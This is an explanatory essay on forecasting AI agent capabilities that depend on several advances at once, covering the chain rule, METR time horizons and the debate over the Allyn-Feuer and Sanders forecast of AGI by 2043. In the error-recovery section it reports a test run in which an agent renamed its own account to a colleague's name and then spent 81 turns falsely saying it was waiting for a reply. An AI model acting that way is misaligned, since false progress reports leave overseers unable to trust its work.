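# Forecasting AI capabilities that need several advances at once

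## Capabilities that need several advances at once

AI forecasters assign probabilities and dates to what AI systems will be able to do. Many forecasts concern a single skill that can be scored, such as performance on a mathematics test. Other capabilities appear only after several advances have been made, and these are harder to forecast because the forecaster has to judge each advance and how the advances are related. An *enabler* is an advance that a capability is thought to require, and its *threshold* is the level at which it stops holding the capability back.

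### A month of office work

An AI agent, meaning a language model that pursues a goal by choosing one action after another in software, might be asked to carry out a company's yearly review of suppliers without supervision. It would have to find the contracts, get missing figures from colleagues, build a spreadsheet and a report, work through two rounds of comments, and correct the supplier records. A skilled person would need a month, or about 160 working hours.

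The month of work has to be a single task, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The four enablers that matter here are memory over long tasks, tool use, error recovery and low cost. They don't all have to come from better models. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for digital work, separates the model from its *harness*, the surrounding software that gives the model context, runs its tools, stores its memory and handles recovery. Progress in either the model or the harness can bring an enabler to its threshold.

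With memory, an agent writing a report in its fourth week of work still follows an instruction from the first, such as to leave out suppliers in a legal dispute. A model works from a context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Even a window of a million tokens (word fragments) fills up, as Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents*. Performance drops well before the limit, and a new session starts blank. Harnesses therefore store notes outside the window and bring them back when needed. *Leto* (2026) presents one such memory system and tests it on chains of dependent subtasks in shopping, travel, search, mathematics and physics. In shopping, its advantage over an agent without memory grew from 1.3 percentage points at the first purchase to 7.3 at the sixth, so memory mattered more as the chain went on. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a newsletter's write-up of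 OpenAI's model after early access, is much more positive and credits the model with staying coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. This is users' testimony rather than a controlled test, but it is a reason not to treat one system's score as representative of the field.

Tool use is harder than it sounds. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes long everyday tasks that require an agent to move between web pages, local files, running code and outside services, and the supplier review adds email and a purchasing database. The agent's actions must also produce the right result. Xu and colleagues give the example of a phone benchmark in which a messaging task is complete only when the intended message appears in the phone's own database. Similarly, an agent that reports correcting a supplier's address has not completed that step if the record still holds the old one.

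Error recovery matters because small errors accumulate. Suppose the review takes 200 dependent steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and errors are independent. If the agent never corrects an error, it completes the review without one about 13% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

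Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. The information needed for a repair was therefore often available but unused. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

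The hourly price is a simple but incomplete measure of an agent's cost. Latent.Space estimated that one thread of GPT-6 Astra costs just under $6 an hour, based on 33 tokens a second at no more than $50 per million tokens. At that rate, 160 hours would cost about $950, although an agent may work faster than a person, and one that launches many helper agents will cost far more per hour. Companies care about the cost per accepted review, which depends partly on how reliable the agent is. If one attempt in five succeeds, an accepted review costs about $4,750, plus the time someone spends identifying the four failed attempts.

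Now suppose the agent has every enabler except error recovery. It finds the contracts, remembers its instructions and costs little. In the first week it misreads a currency column and carries the mistake into every later total. The company gets a well-formatted report with wrong numbers, and tracing the mistake may take as long as redoing the review. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, models work of this kind. The quality of each step multiplies the value of the rest, so one worthless step makes the whole product worthless. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) builds on that theory and concludes that, when steps depend on one another, the share of them exposed to AI can be a misleading predictor of what happens to an occupation.

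*Leto* shows a milder version of the same pattern. The system scored 32% on progress within chains, the best of the methods compared, but completed only 18% of the chains. Most of that difference is of no use to a customer who needs the whole chain.

Lacking one of the four enablers limits the agent so severely because it works unsupervised. If an employee checked the figures every evening, the agent that cannot repair its own errors could still save weeks of work.

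Thresholds also change over time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. A memory threshold based on how this year's model performs in this year's harness may therefore be wrong for next year.

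### Whether, when and how good

"Will agents be able to do the supplier review?" can mean three different questions. One is *whether* the capability will arrive by a stated date, such as the end of 2027, which a forecaster answers with a single probability. Another is *when* it will arrive, which takes a probability distribution over dates. The distribution is more informative because it gives a probability for every deadline. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 might have a median date of 2028 or 2040.

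People discussing when a capability will arrive often have different standards in mind for how good it must be. METR, for example, measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the agent completes at a given success rate. METR reports it at 50% and at 80%, and the two figures for the same agent differ. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of completing every task of that length. An agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An office agent with a one-month horizon at 50% might likewise be dependable for some kinds of project and useless for others.

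Some forecasts fix a date and predict how capable AI will be by then. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks at the end of that year, with a median of 24 hours and a range from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 (80th percentile). By early March a new model's time horizon had been measured at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecasts much too conservative. Forecasting whether or when AI will have a capability instead requires a threshold for success. For the supplier review, the threshold here is that the agent delivers work the company accepts in at least eight out of ten such projects, for less than a skilled employee's monthly pay.

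### The chain rule and what it leaves open

The *conditional probability* of an event is its probability given that stated other events have happened. The chain rule uses conditional probabilities to find the chance that several events all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Let A, B and C stand for memory, tool use and error recovery each reaching its threshold by the end of 2027, and D for low cost. The probability of all four is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A and B and C). This rule is exact however the enablers are related. A forecaster can take them in any order, as long as each factor is conditional on the ones before it.

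If a forecaster considers four enablers separately, gives each a 70% chance, and multiplies, the result is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. This is correct only if the enablers are independent. *Dependence* is the degree to which the arrival of one enabler changes the probability of the others. If all four would arrive together or not at all, because one breakthrough would produce them, the joint probability is 70%.

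The probability of having all four enablers could in principle be zero. Each is missing in 30% of possible futures, and four times 30% is 120%, which is enough for every future to lack at least one if the failures rarely overlap. Nobody expects such an extreme pattern, but a weaker form is easy to imagine if laboratories have fixed budgets and work on memory takes staff away from error recovery.

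The general limits are simple. A joint probability can never exceed the smallest of the individual probabilities. It can never fall below their sum minus one less than their number, or below zero if that figure is negative. For four equally likely enablers:

| Probability of each enabler | Lowest possible joint probability | If independent | Highest possible joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 6% | 50% |
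| 70% | 0% | 24% | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 95% |

When every enabler is very likely, the figure calculated by assuming independence is close to the lowest value the individual estimates allow, so it may be much too low but can't be much too high. In the middle of the table, the individual estimates allow a wide range of joint probabilities, and the result depends mostly on what the forecaster assumes about dependence. Suppose a forecaster gives each enabler a 70% chance on its own, but thinks that good memory would raise the chance of good tool use to 85%, and that each remaining enabler would have a 90% chance once the earlier ones were in place. The product is then 48%, twice the independent figure. One way to constrain these assumptions is to model shared causes, such as larger training runs that improve several abilities together.

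Even a perfect joint probability is only the chance that all four listed enablers are in place. It equals the chance of the capability only if an agent needs all four and no others.

Researchers often measure forecasting accuracy with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If agents meet the threshold by the end of 2027, the forecaster who said 24% scores 0.58 and the one who said 70% scores 0.09. If they do not, the scores are 0.06 and 0.49. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A single outcome is weak evidence of skill, so comparisons need many questions.

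### Three ways to forecast the agent

*Decomposition* means estimating the parts of an outcome and combining them by a rule. In its *conjunctive* form, the forecaster lists the steps that must all happen, estimates the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplies these probabilities using the chain rule. *Holistic judgment* means estimating the whole outcome directly from trends, comparable cases or overall impression. A third approach is to estimate how long each missing piece will take and date the capability by the *last enabler*, the piece that reaches its threshold latest.

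Forecasters can disagree because they break the same question into different parts. In *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), the forecaster Molly Hickman broke down the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in two plausible ways and got 16.1% from one and 1.7% from the other. Hickman also reports fellow forecaster Eli Lifland's objection that listing steps that must all happen assumes a single path to the outcome, when there may be many. Hickman advises trying several decompositions, averaging them with more weight on the sensible ones, and then using intuition to settle on a final forecast.

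Forecasters who judge such a capability as a whole have to decide how far to trust a trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) projected that agents would carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade if the trend of the previous six years held. Progress has since sped up. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models now finish tasks of about a working week, and this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a month after two more doublings, in a little over seven months.

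But those are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI finds in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The supplier review, with its slow colleagues and disputed figures, looks more like the internal work than the benchmark tasks.

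Forecasters who estimate a date for each advance also disagree about whether the advances can be made in parallel or must come one after another. For example, an agent might need another year of work on memory and another two on error recovery. It would be two years away if researchers could work on both at once, but three if they couldn't make real progress on error recovery until memory worked.

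## The case for multiplying the steps

People who favour conjunctive decomposition think forecasters underestimate how much has to go right. It is easy to imagine the supplier-review agent at work in 2027, chasing colleagues for figures, fixing its own mistakes and delivering on time. Because this is a single scene, forecasters are inclined to make a single judgment of how likely it is, without asking how error recovery got good enough or why the company's lawyers let the agent write to the purchasing database. A related error is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than one of the events in it.

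Listing the steps separately makes each assumption easier to challenge. Instead of only calling the whole story unconvincing, a critic can argue that 70% is too high for error recovery, and an engineer and a lawyer can each correct the steps they know about. Multiplying the probabilities is also more reliable than judging the combined chance by intuition. If ten steps each have an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten is only 11%, though most people would call the prospects good.

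### Ten steps to 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to apply this method to AI. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, had written a doctorate on possible successors to the transistor and had done well in several forecasting competitions. They entered the paper in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

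The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI", set the cost at $25 an hour, and required the systems to be in large-scale use by the start of 2043. An AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote best-selling books would not qualify if it cost too much to replace most workers.

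They then named ten things that had to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before it.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms: researchers invent the software for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Learning speed: AGI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost: AI doing one person's work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
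| Robots: companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chips and power: manufacturers and utilities expand enough to supply the AI | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation: governments do not hold up progress past the deadline | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI-caused delay: early AGI does not slow progress, for instance by advising people to stop | 90% | 0.67% |
| War: no conflict, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, causes a decisive delay | 70% | 0.47% |
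| Pandemics: none causes a decisive delay | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depression: no economic collapse causes a decisive delay | 95% | 0.40% |

The technical steps, from algorithms to chips and power, bring the forecast down to about 1% by themselves. The five possible derailments matter much less. There is a 38% chance that none of them derails progress, which lowers the forecast from about 1% to 0.4%.

For the ten steps to multiply to 10%, their probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 79%. The authors' estimates have a geometric mean of 58%. They invited readers to try other numbers in an online calculator and warned that 10% was hard to reach. Even if every software and political step were certain, the remaining three would multiply to 4.4%. The result rises to 14% if all the software and hardware probabilities are doubled, capped at 100%, and neither people nor AIs choose to slow down.

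The ten numbers rest on very different kinds of evidence. For chips and power, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven levels of need, which they treated as equally likely, from under 100,000 silicon wafers and less than one large power plant to over a billion wafers and 10,000 plants. They put the chance of meeting the need at 98% for the lowest levels and under 1% for the highest, with an average of 46% across all seven. For depressions, they assumed that one happens every 200 years, which gives a 10% chance in twenty years, and that half would cause a decisive delay. They call their 70% for regulation a guess.

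The 60% for algorithms rests mainly on past disappointments, such as self-driving cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions of when these would arrive, including one from a 1940 book and eight from Tesla's chief executive. They judged that 27 had failed and that the other four had not yet come due. Early demonstrations had persuaded people that the problem was nearly solved, when cars still had to learn to handle rare and awkward situations. This is good evidence that impressive demonstrations mislead forecasters. It is weaker evidence about algorithms in particular, because a self-driving car may also fail for lack of computing power or data, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count under other steps.

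Their argument about learning speed is more original. A person takes up to thirty years to become a chemist, and spends much of that time trying something, seeing what happens and trying again. An AI chef that has to taste each soufflé before improving the next can't bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a human chef can. If AI of human ability appeared in the late 2030s and had to learn this way, it would miss the deadline even though the algorithms worked. Researchers would therefore have to get around this limit with simulation, huge recordings of people at work, or many copies learning in parallel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this was more likely to fail than to succeed.

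### How the running cost came to 16%

The lowest of the ten probabilities has the longest derivation. It begins with the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. Ajeya Cotra had earlier estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, counting one operation each time a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, passes on a signal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this far too low. They multiplied it by about 1,000 because imitating a single brain cell in one experiment took an artificial network of about 1,000 units. They then multiplied by about 100 because a silent cell is still computing whether to fire, and could fire 100 times a second. The result was 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second.

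They then priced this amount of computing. An H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, delivered about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and they assumed it would rent for $2.50 an hour at scale. Running the equivalent of one brain would therefore cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. To get below $25 an hour and leave room for the cost of training and robots, this figure had to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

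Better chips could supply only a small part of that. Computing per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year. At that rate it would be roughly 38 times better after fifteen years, leaving five years to expand production. Transistors were also running into physical limits on energy use. The authors gave a 50% chance to a tenfold improvement, 40% to a hundredfold one, 8% to a larger one and 2% to none. The rest of the saving had to come from AI that needs less computing than a brain. They said nobody knew how much computing an AGI would need, and spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from one hundred-thousandth of a brain or less up to 100,000 brains or more. The combinations of chip improvement and computing requirement in which an AGI costs less than a human worker have a total probability of 16%.

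Nearly ten of those sixteen percentage points come from the lowest of the ten levels, where AI needs a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation or less. The result therefore depends heavily on where the authors centred their range. Each tenfold reduction in the brain estimate adds about ten percentage points to the step's probability. If they had centred the range on Cotra's 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, the same method would have given about 65%.

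But even changing the most disputed number in the calculation by a factor of 100,000 would have raised the forecast for 2043 only from 0.4% to 1.6%. The online discussion that followed was mainly about whether this is a strength of the method or a sign of a flaw in it.

### The authors' defence and the replies

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they answered two objections in advance.

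One criticism was that they had ignored parallel paths by which AGI might arrive without some of the listed steps. They replied that the steps were generic and didn't depend on any particular algorithm or design. Their one strong assumption was that AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary transistors. They gave several pages of reasons, including that earlier improvements to the transistor had taken decades to go from prototype to factory.

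The other charge was that their probabilities were not truly conditional. They replied that they had assumed a world on its way to AGI, with much faster construction of chip factories and power plants than they would otherwise expect. In such a world they also expected more regulation and a higher risk of war, because a country about to lose its economic and military standing might lash out. They added that the same framework gives 41% for 2100, when there is time to recover from a war and the learning-speed step drops out. This shows that the method can produce high numbers, but not that the conditional estimates for 2043 are right.

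Several readers invoked the multiple-stage fallacy, the idea that a forecaster can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough stages. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected more precisely that the path was needlessly conjunctive, meaning that it required several conditions to hold together when success did not require them all. For example, if success requires the sum of five independent quantities to be above its average, it happens half the time. If a forecaster instead requires all five to be above their own averages, the chance is one in 32. Algorithms, computing and robots are somewhat like this, because strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a very capable AI could do useful work with a clumsy robot.

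Sanders replied that the framework dealt with this by using conditional probabilities. Those correct for dependence between the steps, but the five quantities in the example are independent, so conditioning changes nothing and the mistake of requiring all five remains. The same problem affects the derailments. Christiano thought a war was a reason to expect a delay, which matters only if there is little time to spare. Sanders answered that the 70% for war already left out conflicts too mild to push AGI past the deadline. That is fair, but it makes the figure depend on how early AGI would otherwise arrive, and the authors expected it at the very end of the period if it came at all.

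Another commenter noticed that the list included five things that could derail progress and none that could speed it up. The commenter proposed three: an international race, an expensive superintelligence that solves the remaining technical problems, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world back on track raises the total from 0.4% to 14%, and giving each 1% still raises it to about 3%. The 5% figures may be too generous, since a world that misses the technical steps by decades is hard to rescue, as the commenter acknowledged. But Sanders agreed that he and his co-author had given these possibilities no explicit probability and that including them was very reasonable. This is a large concession, because they had claimed that their forecast would survive responsible disagreement about its inputs.

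Readers also thought some estimates seemed insufficiently conditional on the earlier steps. The estimate for war depends heavily on the risk to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But that step already assumes an enormous expansion of chip production, much of which might take place elsewhere. Sanders agreed that the estimate might rely too much on where chips are made today. Similarly, the estimate for a depression draws on two centuries of history, even though that step assumes cheap AI can already do nearly every job.

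The most damaging objection to the general case for lists was that the steps were ambiguous. When Sanders asked for rival probabilities, Christiano declined because it was unclear what several of the steps referred to. For example, "we invent the algorithms" could mean algorithms that would work with unlimited computing power, or with an affordable amount. On the first reading the step might have been complete in 2023, and on the second it overlaps with the step on running cost. A list exposes assumptions to challenge only if each step describes an event that two people could agree had happened.

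By the end of their exchange, Christiano and Sanders agreed on the source of their disagreement. Christiano expected AI to automate research and development, which would speed up every remaining step at once. Sanders thought AI would have to be close to transformative before this had much effect, because laboratories were limited more by money and computing power than by a shortage of clever people. They disagreed about a common cause of progress on all the technical steps, and the table has no line for it.

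### The steps in late 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a forecast about 2043, so nothing that has happened by late 2026 can refute it. Events so far can only show whether particular steps were easier or harder than they expected.

The algorithms step looks easier now than it did in 2023, when the authors thought something fundamental was missing and cited unreliable chatbots and the troubles of self-driving cars. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and in METR's November 2026 update the best models finish software tasks that take a person about a week. The definition still requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, and models do considerably worse inside real companies than benchmark scores suggest. Even so, it would be hard to defend a chance of only 60% today that the necessary software will exist by 2043.

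There is good evidence that AI can learn office work quickly, but little evidence for other kinds of work. Models have gone from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take days without anything like a thirty-year apprenticeship. One commenter on the paper also pointed out that people spend years in medical school because a senior doctor can't copy knowledge into a student, whereas a skill that one AI has learned can be copied to others. Slow learning remains a problem for work that gives slow feedback and is hard to simulate. Sanders argued that fast learning on some tasks doesn't imply fast learning on all of them, and nobody has shown that AI can learn physical and social jobs quickly.

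Whether a step is complete can depend heavily on what it measures, as running cost shows. GPT-6 Astra costs just under $6 an hour to run, less than a quarter of the $25 limit. But if it completed only one supplier review in five, it would cost roughly $30 for every hour of human work replaced, not counting the cost of checking. The step is already complete for jobs that models do reliably, while for jobs they can't do at all there is no price to compare with the limit.

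Using the brain to estimate how much computing AI needs has clearly aged badly. Christiano objected in 2023 that the authors' estimates implied matching human vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet machines already equalled people on many measurable visual tasks. Self-driving cars were using about 10¹⁴ operations a second, while even 1% of the authors' estimate for the brain would be at least 10,000 times more. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change the estimate, because the cars of the time learned slowly and coped badly with unfamiliar places.

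Progress in language models is least useful for forecasting the robotics step. The authors estimated that a robot body might last 20,000 working hours, so even one costing $200,000 would add only $10 to the hourly price of labour. Doing a tenth of the world's work would take about 40 million new robots a year, far beyond what robot makers have achieved. Some critics would drop this step because they think AI could hire people to do physical work or could transform the world without doing any. But the step is necessary under the contest's definition, which covers nearly all valuable tasks.

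If the software, learning and cost steps were all certain, the remaining seven figures would give 10%, the bottom of the judges' range. But a forecaster can't raise the early steps and leave the later ones alone, because the authors estimated the later ones for a world in which AGI arrives just before the deadline. They advised readers who expected it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially. With each of the five derailment steps at 95%, the total becomes 21%. With robots and chips at 90% each as well, it becomes 63%. The 95% and 90% figures are only illustrations, but they show how much the total can change when evidence about a few steps also changes the estimates for all the others.

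Whether the probabilities of those later steps should be so high depends largely on the question that divided Christiano and Sanders. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, the company planned to have a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026, as a step toward that goal. A plan is weak evidence, but if OpenAI met the 2028 target, AI would have nearly fifteen years left to work on robots, chips and power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that early AGI would speed up progress and investment, but they expected it to arrive late in the period, with little time left to help.

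In a comment on the paper, Sanders estimated about a 3% chance of transformative AGI by 2053, "without much thought", and described progress as an S-shaped curve that might not turn sharply upward within twenty years. Sanders also listed things that AI would not do by 2030, which gives people a way to test this approach before 2043. The list includes driving in any country, working in a shop, doing the laundry and dishes in Sanders's home, and doing all of the job that Sanders held at OpenAI in 2023. Most of these depend on robots or on learning from the physical world, the parts of the calculation for which software provides the least evidence.

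## The case for judging the whole

Readers accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of the "multiple-stage fallacy", a term that came out of the 2016 US presidential election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, and Trump won it the following summer. People who prefer holistic judgment often cite this forecast because they think a very good forecaster went wrong by working through a list of steps. They would rather start from a measure of the whole outcome, or from how often similar things have happened.

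### Six stages at 50%

Silver's article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage, which multiplies to a 1.6% chance of passing all six.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, responded by describing the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky allowed that a low forecast in 2015 might have been reasonable, but thought it was a mistake to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still face even odds at each of the next two.

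Yudkowsky argued that even forecasters who know to use conditional probabilities don't change their minds enough when they only imagine success at the earlier stages. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Republican voters liked Trump far more than experts believed. If they did, he would pass each stage 90% of the time, and otherwise 40% of the time. His chance at the opening stage was then 50%, as Silver thought. But four successes would be strong evidence that voters liked him, and would raise his chance of passing both of the last two stages to 72%, close to the market price. At the start, his chance of passing all six was 11%, about seven times Silver's figure.

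People also hesitate to give any step a very high probability. For the market price to be right, Trump's chances at the last two stages had to be around 90% and 80%, which Yudkowsky thought would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. The effect of this caution grows with the number of steps. If a capability has a 90% chance of arriving and a forecaster splits it into twenty steps, the steps need conditional probabilities averaging 99.5%. A forecaster who gives each step 95% ends up with a 36% chance for the capability, and so is too confident that it won't arrive. Only one of the ten probabilities in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table is above 90%.

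Lists can also leave out *alternative routes*, ways of reaching the outcome without one of the listed steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article based on Yudkowsky's argument, gives Silver's endgame as an example, because Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a convention fight. But this may only mean that the last stage was nearly certain once Trump had passed the fifth. A clearer case would be an office agent that manages without long-term memory because it can cheaply reread all the company's files every morning.

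### The chain rule is still true

Multiplying probabilities is still valid because the chain rule is a theorem. A bad result must therefore come from a bad estimate or an unnecessary step.

The theorem also constrains forecasters who refuse to list steps. Anyone who gives the supplier-review agent a 75% chance by the end of 2027 must give every enabler it needs at least 75%. If there are four enablers, their conditional probabilities must average about 93%. A forecaster who also gives error recovery a 50% chance must change one of the two estimates.

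The example Yudkowsky criticized most harshly was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that one route was much more likely than any alternative. He also wanted to see how well the approach had worked elsewhere before anyone called it a fallacy.

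A commenter doubted that anybody could condition so many estimates properly. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, it might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. Kaufman would have had to allow for possibilities like this across about thirty events.

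Another commenter, who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. Neither this recollection nor Silver's forecast of a single election shows how often lists mislead people. The argument about conditioning is still a reason to keep lists short, because a forecaster can think through how four steps affect one another but probably can't do so for thirty.

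### Finding comparable cases

A forecaster who doesn't multiply the probabilities of individual steps still needs a starting estimate. In *reference-class forecasting*, the forecaster gets one by choosing a class of similar cases and finding out how they turned out, then adjusts it for the new case only where there is good reason to. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Bent Flyvbjerg later developed it for estimating the cost of large construction projects.

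Kahneman used to illustrate the idea with a textbook he helped write in the 1970s for a school course on decision making. His team expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After the team made its estimate, Kahneman asked its curriculum expert how similar groups had done. The expert, who had also guessed about two years, recalled that some 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

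This approach suits capabilities that need several advances. Every finished project in the class had to get all its parts working together, so the record already reflects setbacks that nobody would have listed and any dependence between the parts.

The difficulty is choosing the reference class. Teams writing textbooks are much alike, but it isn't clear what an autonomous office agent resembles. It could be compared to the self-driving car, which arrived many years later than most predictions, or to AI benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, which models tend to master quickly. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that the best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder replacement, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

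Self-driving cars and benchmarks are both defensible reference classes. The supplier review resembles driving in that it takes place in a messy setting where rare mistakes can do serious damage, but it also resembles a benchmark because it takes place on a computer, where a company can give every customer a better agent overnight. A forecaster who uses cars may expect the agent in the late 2030s, while one who uses benchmarks may expect it in 2028. Narrowing the class doesn't solve the problem, because no earlier agent has done a month of office work in place of a person. Silver's question raised the same difficulty, since people who had never held public office had hardly ever won a major party's nomination, but Republicans who led the national polls often had.

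### Measuring the whole with time horizons

Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing AI systems only with earlier AI systems, if one scale covers them all. Ordinary benchmarks don't provide such a scale. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of 2035's AIs, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge them. METR's time horizon measures weak and strong models in the same unit, human working time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, called the time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

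METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its January 2026 set has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than twenty hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. If there are no reliable times, it uses estimates.

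Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. An agent with an h of two hours and a β of 1 would have an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

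The horizon is a composite measure. An agent fails a long task if any ability the task needs breaks down, so its horizon depends on how well those abilities work together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributed longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. A forecaster can extrapolate the horizon without estimating, for example, how error recovery depends on tool use.

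### How fast the horizon grows

The same paper found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR published revised estimates after increasing the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old measurements of the earliest models. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

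The change came mainly from the choice of tasks. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The line between them therefore became steeper, although the models were the same.

Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to a forecast, and so does the starting point. The model that made Cotra's forecasts look too conservative was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Counting from that release, and starting from METR's estimate or from either end of its wide 95% interval, the horizon would reach a working month of 160 hours on these dates:

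| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | September 2028 | November 2027 | April 2027 |
| 12 hours | February 2028 | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| 66 hours | October 2026 | July 2026 | May 2026 |

The dates in the bottom row have already passed. Faisal reports that in METR's November update, the best models were at about 40 hours, or a working week. Starting from 12 hours in February, the figure would have grown to about 33 hours by November with a doubling time of 196 days, or about 55 hours with a doubling time of 131 days. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again.

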